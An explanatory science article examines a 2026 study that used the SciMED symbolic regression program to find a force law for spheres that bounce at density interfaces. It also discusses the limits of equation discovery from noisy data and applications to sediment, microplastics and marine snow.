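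Ynetnews gives no version number or settings for the 2026 search, so it is unclear which operations the researchers allowed. Lazebnik had meanwhile worked on a new way to supply physical knowledge, described in *Knowledge integration for physics-informed symbolic regression using pre-trained large language models* (Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik, 2026). It scores each formula on error, length and a language model's rating of its unit consistency, simplicity and physical realism. The three researchers tested it with three other symbolic regression programs on simulated falls, oscillations and waves. Nothing indicates that the sphere study used it.

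The choice of variables probably mattered more than the version. The models by Abaid's and Mortenfeld's teams both track the sphere's motion and a parcel or film of light liquid whose state depends on what happened earlier. Nobody measured the film on the 10 mm spheres, so it could not be a column in SciMED's table. Unless the researchers supplied a substitute for it, the program could only look for a force that depends on the sphere's present motion, its position and the fixed properties of the sphere and liquids.

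## The new equation and how it was tested

The equation, its error figures and its list of variables were not available at the time of writing. Ynetnews described the study on September 16, 2026. Three weeks earlier, the University of Haifa's list of Lazebnik's publications included no paper with Mortenfeld, so the work was probably very new.

According to the news account, the researchers calculated each sphere's speed and acceleration from its recorded path, gave the data to SciMED and picked one of the formulas it produced. They then compared that formula with an existing model.

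The motion of the spheres also limits what any such formula can look like. In particular, if the force depends only on where a sphere is and how fast it is moving, a sphere that bounces can never sink through.

### From recorded paths to a choice of formula

Rearranged for the stratification force, and without the history force, the equation of motion is

$$F_S=(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g-\tfrac12\rho_fA_sC_d\,U|U|-\left(\rho_s+\tfrac12\rho_f\right)V_s\frac{dU}{dt}$$

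The calculated force depends on which terms the researchers kept. If the example sphere slows by 36 mm/s in one second, added mass contributes 10 micronewtons to that force, or two-thirds of the sphere's net weight in the lower layer. The entrained-film model has no added-mass term. Anyone who puts the new formula into an existing model therefore has to use the same added mass and drag law that the researchers used to derive it.

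In their earlier analysis, Mortenfeld and colleagues found the speed by fitting a straight line through successive positions, with an uncertainty of 0.5 mm/s. Two speeds measured this way half a second apart would give the force on the example sphere to within about 1.2 micronewtons, which is precise enough if the sphere lingers.

The choice of variables for SciMED matters just as much. Acceleration is risky to include because the researchers need it to calculate the force. A program given the net weight, the drag and the acceleration could score perfectly by rediscovering the equation above, and the researchers would learn nothing about the liquid.

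According to Ynetnews, the researchers chose a formula that fitted the data and kept "mathematical simplicity and physical logic". Researchers can't judge either of those qualities from the data alone. Taskin and colleagues, who include Lazebnik, list conservation laws, symmetry and a preference for few terms among the principles that guide such searches, but a scientist still has to decide how much weight to give each. Another group using the same principles might have published a different equation, as with the three nearly equal candidates for the delay formula.

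### What the force has to do at each stage

The new formula can't be evaluated for the example sphere, but it is possible to calculate the values it would have to give. The calculations in the table are based on the same drag law as before and on the assumption that the sphere carries enough light liquid to bounce just below the interface. Forces are in micronewtons.

| Moment | Speed | Net weight | Stratification force required |
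|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking through the upper layer | 54 mm/s | 77 | 0 |
| Sinking slowly below the interface | 6 mm/s, steady | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Lowest point of the bounce | 0 | 15.4 | more than 15.4 |
| Rising | 2 mm/s upward, steady | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| Highest point of the bounce | 0 | 15.4 | less than 15.4 |
| Sinking after full recovery | 18 mm/s | 15.4 | 0 |

The force is zero in both uniform layers, but only after the sphere has lost its light liquid. A formula based on the local density gradient, like the four that Verso's team tested, would bring the force to zero too early, and one that ignores the gradient may never bring it to zero.

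One quick check is to give both layers the same density; the force should then be zero. The earlier delay formula failed this check. Another check is to divide the force by $(\rho_2-\rho_1)V_s\,g$, which is 62 micronewtons for the example sphere. The result is the volume of attached upper-layer liquid that would produce the same force, as a fraction of the sphere's volume. A formula can make this sphere rise in the lower layer only if it gives a fraction above 0.25.

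It also matters whether the program looks for a force or for a drag coefficient. *Pairwise interaction of in-line spheroids settling in a linearly stratified fluid* uses a coefficient that, for a sphere, comes down to

$$C=\frac{4\,(\rho_s/\rho_f-1)\,g\,a}{3\,U^2}$$

This works for steady sinking, but $C$ grows rapidly as the sphere slows. For the example sphere in the lower layer, $C$ is 1.06 at 18 mm/s and about 11,000 at 0.18 mm/s. It has no finite value when the sphere stops, whereas a force stays finite throughout. A program built to predict $C$ would mostly fit the few moments around each reversal, where $C$ is least meaningful.

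The final fading of the stratification force is the hardest stage to check against these recordings. Mortenfeld and colleagues fitted curves to the recovery of bouncing spheres and found an average time constant of 26 seconds. If drag, net weight and the stratification force nearly balance during this recovery, that force still equals half the net weight 26 seconds after the start of the fitted curve, a fifth after 52 seconds and 7 percent after 78 seconds.

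The camera covered a height of 300 mm. A sphere at the bouncing threshold in the example liquids would have a terminal velocity of about 7 mm/s. If the interface was halfway down the picture, that sphere would leave the view after about 40 seconds, at 80 percent of its terminal velocity and with an upward force of more than a quarter of its net weight still acting on it. So for many bouncing spheres, any formula for the last stage of the force would be an extrapolation beyond what the camera recorded.

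### Matching a force and reproducing a path

There are two ways to test a force law against a recorded path, and they can give very different verdicts.

The easier way is to treat every camera frame as a separate data point. The researcher calculates the force at each frame and compares it with the force the formula gives for the measured position and speed. Many equation-finding programs also learn this way. *Pixel2Phys* (2026), for example, describes a system that extracts equations from video. The system estimates rates of change from neighboring frames, builds a library of possible terms such as powers, sines and exponentials, and keeps the few that best fit those rates.

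The harder test uses only the start of the recording. The researcher puts the formula into the equation of motion, gives the sphere its initial position and speed, and calculates the rest of the path step by step, without correcting it against the measurements. An error in the force changes the speed and then the next position, so the formula then calculates the force at a place where the real sphere was not at that moment.

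Near a bounce, small errors in the force have large effects. If the true force on the example sphere levels off at 14 micronewtons, the sphere slows to 3.7 mm/s and keeps sinking. A formula that gives 10 percent too much force predicts that the sphere stops, and one that gives 10 percent too little predicts that it keeps sinking at 5.9 mm/s. Both formulas would look like a good fit on a plot of measured against predicted force.

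Ynetnews reports that the equation reproduced the long stay. This suggests that the researchers calculated whole trajectories, because a long stay is a feature of a path. But the claim could also mean only that the equation gave roughly the right force at that stage of the measured path.

### Why present position and speed are not enough

Suppose that the force on a sphere depends only on its depth, its speed and fixed properties such as the densities, viscosities and diameter. If the sphere sinks, reverses, rises a little and starts to sink again, can it get past the depth where it first reversed?

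At the top of its rise the sphere is at rest, but it was moving when it passed that depth on its first descent. To sink past the depth where it first stopped, it must still be moving when it reaches that depth again. The second descent is therefore slower than the first at the upper depth and faster at the lower one, so at some depth in between the sphere must have the same speed on both descents.

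At that depth, the sphere has the same speed as it did on its first descent, so the formula gives the same force. The sphere then repeats the rest of that descent, including the stop and the reversal, and never sinks below its first turning point.

This holds for any ordinary formula of this kind, however long or accurate. Adding the entry speed or the Reynolds and Froude numbers of the two layers makes no difference, because those stay the same for a given sphere as it crosses. Adding acceleration doesn't normally help either. If the equation of motion gives a single acceleration for each depth and speed, the acceleration adds no information. If it gives several, the equation doesn't determine the path.

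If the example sphere carries a film of upper-layer liquid that stays at 30 percent of the sphere's volume, the upward force depends only on depth. Together, the sphere and film have an average density of 1111.5 kg/m³, slightly less than the lower layer's 1112 kg/m³. The sphere can sink past its resting depth and rise again, which looks like a bounce, but it then bobs until it settles 0.8 mm above the bottom of a 20 mm interface, where it stays. Verso's force law can trap particles inside the interface in the same way.

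Mortenfeld and colleagues report that all of their spheres eventually settled, including the six that came to a complete stop. A formula based only on a sphere's position and speed can't explain how a stopped sphere starts sinking again. Neither quantity is changing, so the formula keeps giving the same force and the sphere would stay where it is. Such a formula could in principle describe the spheres that slowed without reversing, but not the full crossing of any that bounced or stopped.

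Something other than the sphere's position and speed has to change while it lingers, and in the entrained-film model that is the film's volume. A film that starts at 30 percent of the example sphere's volume holds the sphere up until the film shrinks to 25 percent. If the film loses 2 percent of its remaining volume each second, this takes about nine seconds. The sphere then sinks, even though its position and speed may be the same as before.

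These two situations have the same depth and speed but different films. With a film of 30 percent, the upward force in the lower layer is 18.5 micronewtons and a sphere at rest rises. With a film of 20 percent, the force is 12.3 micronewtons and the sphere sinks. A formula that uses only depth and speed must predict the same force for both, and its best compromise is the average, 15.4 micronewtons. That is off by only about 3 micronewtons in each case, but it equals the sphere's net weight, so the formula predicts that the sphere will neither rise nor sink.

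The time since the sphere entered the interface could be used in place of the missing film volume. The camera records it, so it could easily be a column in SciMED's table, and a force that fades with time can release a bouncing sphere. Verso's law already uses time in this way once a particle has left the interface. However, elapsed time doesn't measure how much liquid the sphere picked up or how fast it is losing that liquid, so the formula would have to get both from the properties of the sphere and the liquids. It would also be unclear when to start the clock for a sphere released inside the interface or one that crosses several interfaces in a row.

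Two of the study's three researchers had described a broader version of this difficulty a few months earlier. In *Moving from table to graph in physics-informed spatio-temporal symbolic regression*, Lazebnik and Liberzon (2026) argue that symbolic regression on ordinary tables ignores how data points depend on one another in time and space, which makes it a poor fit for systems governed by differential equations. They propose representing the data as a graph instead. It is unknown whether the sphere study used that approach.

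Lazebnik told Ynetnews that the study is important partly because it describes the phenomenon "with a single formula". That formula could describe a full bounce, in which the sphere sinks, rises and sinks again, only if it includes time or some measure of the entrained liquid. If it includes only the sphere's present motion and fixed properties, the reported reversals would have to come from comparing forces along measured paths, or from calculated paths that end before the sphere sinks through.

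### The comparison with an existing model

According to Ynetnews, the existing model in the comparison describes the extra force "using a mathematical variable". This variable could be the attached volume $V_c$ in the law by Verso and colleagues or the film volume $V_e$ in the entrained-film model. Liberzon helped develop both models.

| Model | How it represents the dragged-down liquid | What has to be fitted | Can a sphere reverse and then sink through? |
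|---|---|---|---|
| Abaid's | a separate parcel with its own speed and density | mixing constants, and the parcel's mass for each bead | yes |
| Verso's | an attached volume that shrinks only below the interface | one set of constants for all particles | not if it stops inside the interface |
| Entrained film | a film that grows and drains | entrainment and drainage constants | yes |
| 2026 equation | not known | not known | it reproduced reversals "in some cases" |

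Outperforming Verso's law on these spheres would be a modest achievement, because the law's constants come from particles with lower Reynolds numbers, whereas the researchers selected the new equation using the 10 mm spheres. A fair comparison would first refit the law's constants to the same data.

The entrained-film model is harder to improve on, since it can already produce a bounce and a recovery. But Mortenfeld and colleagues compared it with only two measured trajectories. If its two constants have to change from sphere to sphere, a new equation with one set of constants for all 321 releases would be more useful, even if it followed each path less closely.

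A lower error also means little if the researchers measured it on the data that produced the formula. Even a formula that merely fits one trajectory will do well on held-back frames from that same trajectory, because neighboring camera frames are nearly identical.

Holding back whole spheres is better, but holding back every sphere released on a given day is better still, because spheres released on the same day usually sank through the same pair of liquids. The team released about 15 spheres a day, so the 76 analyzed releases in glycerol mixtures represent only about five days, and perhaps five pairs of liquids. Most of the evidence on viscosity comes from those few pairs. A good result on a glycerol mixture the program had been given no data from would therefore be stronger evidence than hundreds of additional frames from a mixture it had already been given.

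The formula's measured error could also depend on whether the researchers averaged over spheres or over frames. Bouncing spheres make up only 11 percent of the trajectories, but if each stays in view for a minute and every other sphere for about 11 seconds, they supply around 40 percent of the frames.

Even an equation with no stratification force does fairly well for spheres that cross smoothly, so they are a weak test of the new equation. For spheres that slow down sharply, the useful measures are the lowest speed and the time to recover. For bouncing spheres, they are the depth of the reversal, the height of the rise, the retention time, how many of the 33 reversed in the calculation, and how many other spheres the calculation wrongly showed reversing. The phrase "in some cases" could mean that only some spheres bounced and the equation reproduced them, or that the equation reproduced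 some of the bounces and missed others.

The longest stays may be missing from the test. Mortenfeld and colleagues disregarded spheres that floated for longer than the camera's memory could record, because they needed the later descent to find each sphere's final speed. The new study reportedly includes 12 releases that the earlier analysis left out because it could not fit a recovery curve to them. Without that curve, the new study's researchers would have needed another way to find the density of those 12 spheres.

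## What the AI contributed and how reliable such formulas are

People made most of the decisions behind the 2026 equation, and SciMED did most of the searching. If the researchers used the program as its developers had described it, they divided the work like this:

| Step | What people did | What SciMED did |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | built the tank, released and filmed the spheres | nothing |
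| Calculating the force | chose the drag law and the other terms | nothing |
| Variables | listed the candidates | picked one from each group |
| Search | set the allowed operations and the penalty for length | built and scored formulas, and fitted their constants |
| Final choice | selected one formula | supplied the candidates |

The published version of SciMED contains no language model, and its only information about liquids is what people put into its table and settings.

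Lazebnik told Ynetnews that the AI helped the researchers search within limits set by the data and known physics. He said it had neither taken over their work nor found a natural law by itself. This modest description fits the table better than some earlier publicity did. A post on the Tel Aviv laboratory's website, *SciMED is out and creates waves* (alexlib5, 2023), said the program "has the potential to revolutionize the way we discover physical laws".

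The two leading explanations for why sinking particles can briefly rise, buoyant liquid and an upward jet, came from earlier experiments and simulations that did not use SciMED. The Ynetnews headline rightly credits the researchers, but it overstates the AI's role by saying they used AI "to explain why sinking particles can briefly move upward".

### Describing a force and explaining it

A formula can give the right force without showing what causes it. The example sphere stays still in the lower layer if something pushes it up with a force of 15.4 micronewtons. A film of light liquid with a quarter of the sphere's volume would provide that force, and so would an upward current of 18 mm/s. A formula that gives 15.4 micronewtons is equally correct in both cases.

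The form of an equation can still provide a clue. A force that grew in proportion to the density difference between the layers and faded as quickly as a film drains would be evidence for the film. But a jet might produce a similar pattern over the range of the experiments, so someone would have to measure the film or the flow around the sphere.

Astronomy has a well-known example of this gap. Kepler established in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse, and Newton's theory followed only in 1687 (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025, *Bayesian symbolic regression*). Kepler's ellipse was accurate and useful for the 78 years in between.

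The physical laws governing sinking spheres are already known. Simulations of bouncing solve the standard equations of fluid motion, but they are slow and don't produce a short formula for the force. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, consider this kind of problem especially promising for symbolic regression because the large-scale behavior is hard to derive from the underlying laws. A successful formula summarizes the result of known physics.

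### Different formulas that fit equally well

The two drag laws used earlier for the example sphere show how hard it can be to identify the right formula from data. One is $11.68/\sqrt{Re}$ and the other is the textbook formula $0.4+24/Re+6/(1+\sqrt{Re})$.

| Reynolds number | Short drag law | Textbook formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 245 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 2.61 | 2.70 |
| 60 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
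| 120 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Between Reynolds numbers of 20 and 120, the two laws differ by less than 4 percent, so telling them apart would take many measurements if the data had 5 percent noise. Outside that range they differ by factors of two to seven, and the textbook formula is much closer to measured drag.

This problem is common. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) notes that different formulas can give nearly identical predictions over the observed range, and therefore calls for measuring uncertainty about the formula itself.

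The formula with the best score may be the wrong one. Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano (2026), in *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression*, searched for the relation between the mass and brightness of stars, which astronomers commonly describe with a power law. They kept only short formulas, as an expert might, and ranked them by fit. In the trial they present, the power law ranked fourth and sixth. An astronomer would recognize it in that list, but the stratification force has no accepted law to look for.

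Ikeda and colleagues also mixed data from two relationships, a straight line and an S-shaped curve. Their program kept a varied collection of good formulas and, in the trial they show, recovered both forms. The exact S-shaped form never appeared among the top three candidates from two standard searches. The sphere data could be similarly difficult, since 33 of the 309 analyzed spheres bounced and most of the others never reversed.

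The measure of error affects which spheres the formula fits. Ikeda's team used the median error, which doesn't depend on how large the errors are in the worst-fitting half of the data. With that measure, a formula could score well on the sphere data even if it got every bounce wrong. SciMED's default score includes the largest single error, so one badly tracked sphere could change which formula is chosen.

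### Noise

Several leading programs for finding formulas from data fail when the data are noisy. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports the share of problems that programs solved with clean data and with 10 percent noise in the quantity being predicted. Its Strogatz problems come from simulated systems that change over time, and its Feynman problems come from physics lectures.

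| Program | Problems | Solved without noise | Solved with 10 percent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | Strogatz | 99.3% | 65.0% |
| Operon | Strogatz | 86.4% | 5.0% |
| RASR | Feynman | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Flash-ANSR | Feynman | 89.5% | 70.5% |
| AI Feynman | Feynman | 73.2% | 9.9% |

Operon's formulas on the Feynman problems also grew from 70 to 89 elements as it fitted the noise. RASR, the paper's own program, tolerated noise best, but even with clean data it solved only 22.1 percent of the problems with six or more variables. A force law for sinking spheres could need that many, because Verso's team counted five dimensionless numbers for the minimum speed alone, and a force law must also account for the sphere's position and speed.

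Ten percent noise is realistic for these experiments. If the random position error is 0.3 mm, smoothing over half a second still leaves a force error of 1.8 micronewtons, or 12 percent of the force that holds the example sphere in place. If the position error is 0.001 mm, noise is a much smaller problem.

Noise can make even a straight line hard for a program to find. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated points from the line $y=4.1x-2.3$, added different amounts of noise, and gave them to PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program. With its default settings, PySR found the line when the noise was low but overfitted badly when it was high. A program based on probability theory sometimes chose a formula simpler than the true line, but the resulting error was very small compared with the noise.

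Good predictions do not guarantee a correct formula. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) reports cases with 5 percent noise in which the symbolic search returned the wrong equation, although a flexible statistical model fitted to the same data described the average behavior reasonably well. The search used deliberately loose limits on formula length, which made a wrong equation more likely.

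The broadest recent comparison also found few correct formulas. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 data sets, 12 of which came from physics and related fields. Only one method recovered one of the known physical laws, a relation between the brightness of certain stars and how quickly they pulsate.

For Newton's law of gravitation, the closest formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation but left out the distance between the two masses. For Kepler's relation between a planet's distance from the Sun and the length of its year, the closest formula fitted almost perfectly:

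$$1.98\,\tanh(0.66\,a-0.56)+0.78$$

Here $a$ is the rescaled distance. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the formula gives all sufficiently distant planets years of nearly the same length. In reality, the year keeps getting longer with distance.

These tests were hard because the Kepler set has only six data points and the gravitation set has 30, with 10 percent noise. The sphere study has far more measurements, but they come from a limited number of liquid pairs.

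### Outside the measured range

A formula with the right form can still be inaccurate outside the range of the data used to fit it. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), errors stayed low within that range in every noise test, but some were high outside it. In one case, the program had found the correct form, and the error came from poorly fitted constants. Formulas with exponentials were particularly vulnerable.

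Verso's force law for spheres uses an exponential to describe how the force fades. If the fitted time constant is 10 percent too long, the predicted force is about 10 percent too high after one time constant, 31 percent too high after three, and 73 percent too high after six. The force is small by then, but the error can still matter for a sphere that barely sinks, because its net weight is also small.

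*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) tests formulas on two sets of data, one within the training range and one entirely outside it. For the spheres, measurements in the most viscous glycerol mixture could serve as the second set.

### Constraints, held-out data and simplicity

One good way to reduce these problems is to impose physical constraints. Bartlett and colleagues list several, including consistent units, conservation laws, known limiting behavior and an existing theory with only one part missing. The sphere study uses the last of these, so the program has to find only the stratification force. This makes the search much easier, but the result absorbs any error in the drag law.

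Good constraints help most when the data are noisy. *Read Before You Fit* (Banerjee and Rahman, 2026) used a language model to turn written descriptions of four biological systems into formal constraints on the equations. With clean data, these constraints cut the worst error in an equation's form by nearly two-thirds, to 0.499. With noisy data they cut it by more than nine-tenths, to 1.095. But all four systems already had published equations, so the descriptions came from fields that understood them fairly well. A constraint based on a mistaken explanation could exclude the right formula.

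Held-out data can expose a formula that fits only its training set. A related approach requires one formula to work in several experiments from the start. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, de França and colleagues, 2025) compares four programs that do this. Each program searches for a single form of equation, fits its constants separately to each data set, and combines the errors. Two of them score a formula by the data set it fits worst, so good fits elsewhere cannot make up for a failure in one experiment.

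For the spheres, each pair of liquids could be treated as a separate data set. A formula that fitted salt water well but failed in glycerol would get a poor score. But if the formula's constants had to change for every pair, it could not predict what would happen in a new pair. Russeil and colleagues point out the same limitation for an old set of pipe-friction experiments, where the pipe's roughness should ideally be a variable in the equation.

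Preferring simpler formulas is the most common defense against fitting noise. It usually helps, but it can also lead to the wrong formula. The short drag law has 4 elements and the textbook formula has 12, so at SciMED's normal penalty of 0.05 per element, the textbook formula is penalized 0.4 more. If the data covered only Reynolds numbers from 20 to 120, the short law would probably score better, although it fails badly outside that range.

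People also have to decide what counts as simple. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo criticize the usual method because it relies on separate rules of thumb to measure error, measure complexity and choose the best compromise between them. They prefer the formula that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the formula and its errors. With enough data, this method finds the true formula if that formula is among the candidates and the errors are independent.

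In an approximate version of their method, one more constant is worth adding if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than a fraction $(\ln N)/N$, where $N$ is the number of independent measurements. If each of the 321 spheres counts as one measurement, the reduction must be at least 1.8 percent. But at 500 frames a second and 11 seconds per sphere, the recordings contain about 1.8 million frames. If every frame counts as independent, the threshold falls below 0.001 percent, and almost any extra constant would pass. Neighboring frames share many of the same errors, so the 1.8 percent threshold is closer to the correct one.

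### A neural network for sinking spheres

Researchers who need only predictions don't need a readable formula. In *Data-driven modeling of a settling sphere in a quiescent medium*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on about 200 recordings of a sphere sinking through ordinary water. (This is a different group from the Wang team that studied bouncing.) The spheres were 6 mm wide and 1.77 times as dense as water, and they drifted sideways irregularly as they sank.

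The team compared two kinds of network. The simpler one takes the sphere's position and gives its velocity, from which a computer calculates the path step by step. It has only about 450 adjustable numbers, but they don't show how drag or buoyancy works. The other network adds random variation.

Both networks gave accurate average times for sinking 50 diameters. Measured in units of the time a sphere takes to sink one diameter at terminal velocity, the average was 55.8 in the experiments, 56.2 for the simpler network (an error of 0.7 percent) and 55.6 for the random one (0.4 percent). But this is a fairly easy test, because assuming terminal velocity throughout gives 50, about 10 percent below the experimental average. The team had also trained the random network on all the recordings used for the comparison.

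The networks predicted the early motion less accurately, when the speed changed quickly. The random network sometimes produced unrealistic sideways jumps just after release. When trained on only 20 recordings, both networks failed to reproduce the average sideways drift. A network trained on bounces might have the same problem, since the sphere data contain only 18 bounces in salt water and 15 in glycerol mixtures.

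The simpler network would also need a different design to describe a bounce. If velocity depends only on position, a sphere moving vertically can never reverse, because it would stop at the turning point and stay there. Adding speed as an input would allow a reversal but, as with a formula, the sphere still could not sink through afterward.

All the spheres in the neural-network study had the same size and density and sank through the same liquid, so the networks have no input for these properties. A force law that includes them can at least make a prediction for a new sphere, and researchers can test that prediction.

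### Letting language models do more of the work

Some newer systems let language models make decisions that SciMED leaves to people or to random search. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model receives descriptions of the variables, up to 100 rows of data and the results of earlier rounds. It then chooses the variables and operations, proposes new combinations and can suggest a maximum depth for the formula tree. A conventional program still searches for the formula. *LLM-ODE* (Ziaei Bideh and Gryak, 2026) uses a language model inside the search itself to propose new equations based on the best ones so far. On 91 systems that change over time, this worked better than standard genetic searches.

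Lazebnik has moved in this direction too. The system by Taskin and colleagues, which uses a language model to help score formulas, gave better results when its instructions contained more information about the problem. MEDA, a July 2026 system that Lazebnik developed with Eran Segal of the Weizmann Institute of Science and two other researchers, starts earlier in the process. According to Ynetnews' *Newton, Meet AI*, several language-model agents work with mathematical search tools. They read scientific papers, turn their findings into variables and constraints, and write differential equations that researchers can inspect and test.

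The team tested MEDA on 12 systems, including predators and prey, epidemics, nerve activity, the spread of fake news and chronic wounds. MEDA identified the relevant variables in all of them. Five mathematicians with doctorates rated the biological plausibility of the equations. Those from the full system averaged about 0.97, compared with about 0.60 for models based on data alone. For chronic wounds, adding data points produced a perfect fit to the curve, but the equations did not reflect the medical mechanism.

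These are strong results for recovering plausible mechanisms, but some of the test systems are textbook examples. The predator-prey literature, for example, already contains equations that a language model could find and adapt. A high plausibility score means that experts found an equation reasonable, but the equation may still fail to predict a new experiment.

A system like MEDA could still help with the main obstacle in the sphere study, the unmeasured volume of entrained liquid. If it read the earlier papers, it could find the idea of a draining film and write a second equation for the film's volume. It would also find the disagreement over whether buoyant liquid or an upward jet lifts the sphere. More reading would not settle that, so researchers would have to build a model of each explanation and find an experiment for which the two models predict different results.

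## From laboratory spheres to lakes, estuaries and treatment tanks

According to Ynetnews, the motion of particles through layered liquids matters for sediment in lakes and river estuaries, the spread of pollutants, wastewater treatment and the separation of materials. Most of the particles involved are far smaller than the 10 mm laboratory spheres, and many are porous or irregular.

### Which particles an interface would slow

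Consider an estuary where fresh water with a density of 1000 kg/m³ lies on brackish water with a density of 1020 kg/m³. Metelkin and Vowinckel (2024), in *On the parameters of common settling velocity models for porous sediment aggregates*, review a formula that gives sinking speeds at both low and high Reynolds numbers:

$$U=\frac{R\,g\,a^2}{18\,\nu+\sqrt{0.75\,C_2\,R\,g\,a^3}},\qquad R=\frac{\rho_s-\rho_f}{\rho_f}$$

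Here $C_2$ is the drag coefficient at high speed, about 0.4 for a smooth sphere. The table uses this formula for the brackish layer. The last column gives $\varphi_c$ in multiples of the particle's volume.

| Particle | Diameter (mm) | Speed (mm/s) | Reynolds number | Fresh water needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example sphere, in its own two liquids | 10 | 18 | 122 | 0.25 |
| Coarse silt grain | 0.063 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 82 |
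| Polystyrene bead, 1050 kg/m³ | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Polystyrene bead, 1050 kg/m³ | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

A silt grain is so much denser than water that the interface hardly affects it. If the density changes over 20 cm, the buoyancy frequency is about 1 per second, and Verso's force law predicts that the grain would carry 2.6 times its own volume of light water. That would cancel only 3 percent of its net weight. The law is far outside its tested range here, but even if it were wrong by a factor of five, the grain would keep sinking.

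The drag law is a bigger problem, because the one Mortenfeld's team calibrated predicts that this grain would sink at 9 mm/s, nearly three times too fast. If the new equation was derived with that law, users can't simply replace it with a better one for silt.

Clay and fine silt rarely sink as separate grains, however. They stick together in loose clumps called flocs, which contain most of the mass in muddy water. In a common model, a floc's excess density falls as it grows:

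$$R_{floc}=R_{grain}\left(\frac{a}{a_p}\right)^{n-3}$$

Here $a_p$ is the diameter of the particles that make up the floc, and $n$ measures how compactly they are packed (3 for a solid). If $a_p$ is 4 micrometers and $n$ is 2, a 0.2 mm floc is only 2 percent solid. With fresh water in its pores, its density is 1033 kg/m³, and it would stop in the brackish layer if it carried attached fresh water equal to 65 percent of its volume. A 0.4 mm floc would have a density of about 1017 kg/m³ and would float on the interface until salt entered its pores.

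An equation for sediment would therefore have to cover low Reynolds numbers and particles whose density changes as they sink. Microplastics are more like the laboratory spheres, because some plastics are only slightly denser than water. Verso's law predicts that the 1 mm bead would carry enough light water to cancel 70 percent of its net weight, slowing it from 11 to about 4 mm/s. The law is based partly on polystyrene spheres of about this size, so it may be a better choice here than an equation derived from 10 mm spheres.

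Separating plastics by density in layered salt water would probably resemble the experiments most closely, because the pieces can be several millimeters across and the operator can choose the liquids. The equation would have to be accurate for pieces barely denser than the lower layer. These pieces are sensitive to small differences in density, which could help separate two plastics or leave pieces suspended at the interface, clogging the tank.

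### Gradual layering

In the experiments, the interface was one to five sphere diameters thick. In the ocean, density usually changes over several to tens of meters, so a 1 mm particle may sink 10,000 times its own diameter to cross that layer. The buoyancy frequency was 1.2 to 4 per second in the tank. In the ocean it is usually between 0.001 and 0.1 per second, and it reaches about 1 only in the most strongly layered estuaries and fjords.

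Even the 20 cm interface in the estuary example is 200 bead diameters thick, which changes the result for the polystyrene bead. Under Verso's law, all the light water stays attached until the bead leaves the interface, then drains over the next 13 diameters. If the water also drained over that distance inside the interface, the bead would lose it almost as fast as it collected more. Only about 7 percent of the original estimate would remain, enough to cancel 5 percent of the bead's net weight instead of 70 percent.

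Mortenfeld and colleagues limit their own findings to sharp interfaces and leave gradual layering for later work.

### Porous particles

Much of the organic material that sinks through the ocean does so as marine snow, loose clumps of debris that are more than half a millimeter across and often over 95 percent water. The clumps carry carbon away from the surface, and the deeper they sink before microbes break them down, the longer that carbon stays out of the atmosphere.

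Ahmerkamp, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Settling of highly porous and impermeable particles in linear stratification*, studied such particles in liquids whose density increases steadily with depth. They made ten balls of polyester fiber about 14 mm across and sank them through 13 different density gradients. The liquids contained 60 to 90 percent glycerol, which slowed the balls to Reynolds numbers typical of marine snow. A camera recorded how the liquid around each ball distorted a pattern of dots on the tank wall, and the team reconstructed the liquid's density from the distortion. They also simulated spheres that salt could diffuse into but water could not flow through.

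A porous sphere carries lighter liquid both around itself and in its pores. The outer layer slows the exchange of salt, because the pores take up salt from this lighter layer and not directly from the surrounding water. In the simulations with strong layering, the buoyancy of the liquid in and around a porous sphere was 2 to 7 times that of the liquid around a solid one at a Reynolds number of 0.1. At a Reynolds number of 1, it was 8 to 44 times as great. (Ahmerkamp's team use the radius in their Reynolds numbers, so these values are twice theirs.)

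For ocean conditions, the team calculated that particles less than 0.4 mm across take up to 10 percent longer to sink, mainly because of extra drag. Particles over 1 mm across slow by 10 to nearly 100 percent, mainly because of the light water in their pores. The higher figures apply only to strong layering. At a common buoyancy frequency of 0.05 per second, a 2 mm particle slows by 5 to 15 percent.

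These figures may be somewhat too high. The simulations gave a larger density difference around the particle than the team measured, possibly because the fiber balls let some water through and had not quite reached a steady speed.

If salt enters slowly enough, diffusion controls the sinking speed. Hunt, Camassa and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-limited settling of highly porous particles in density-stratified fluids*, derived a formula for this case:

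$$U_{dif}=\frac{15\,\kappa\,\Delta_s}{r^2\,|d\rho/dy|}$$

Here $r$ is the radius, $\kappa$ is how fast salt diffuses inside the particle, and $\Delta_s$ is the extra density due to the solid material. A particle that sinks faster than this doesn't absorb salt quickly enough, so it becomes too light for its surroundings and slows down. Larger particles sink more slowly because salt takes longer to reach their centers.

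Hunt and colleagues combine this speed with the ordinary speed for slow, viscous sinking, $U_{vis}=2g\Delta_s r^2/(9\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the liquid's viscosity:

$$\frac1U=\frac1{U_{dif}}+\frac1{U_{vis}}$$

For particles with $\Delta_s$ of 0.5 kg/m³ in water with a buoyancy frequency of 0.2 per second, this gives:

| Diameter (mm) | Sinking speed (mm/s) | What mainly limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
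| 0.6 | 0.10 | drag |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | drag and diffusion equally |
| 6 | 0.29 | diffusion |

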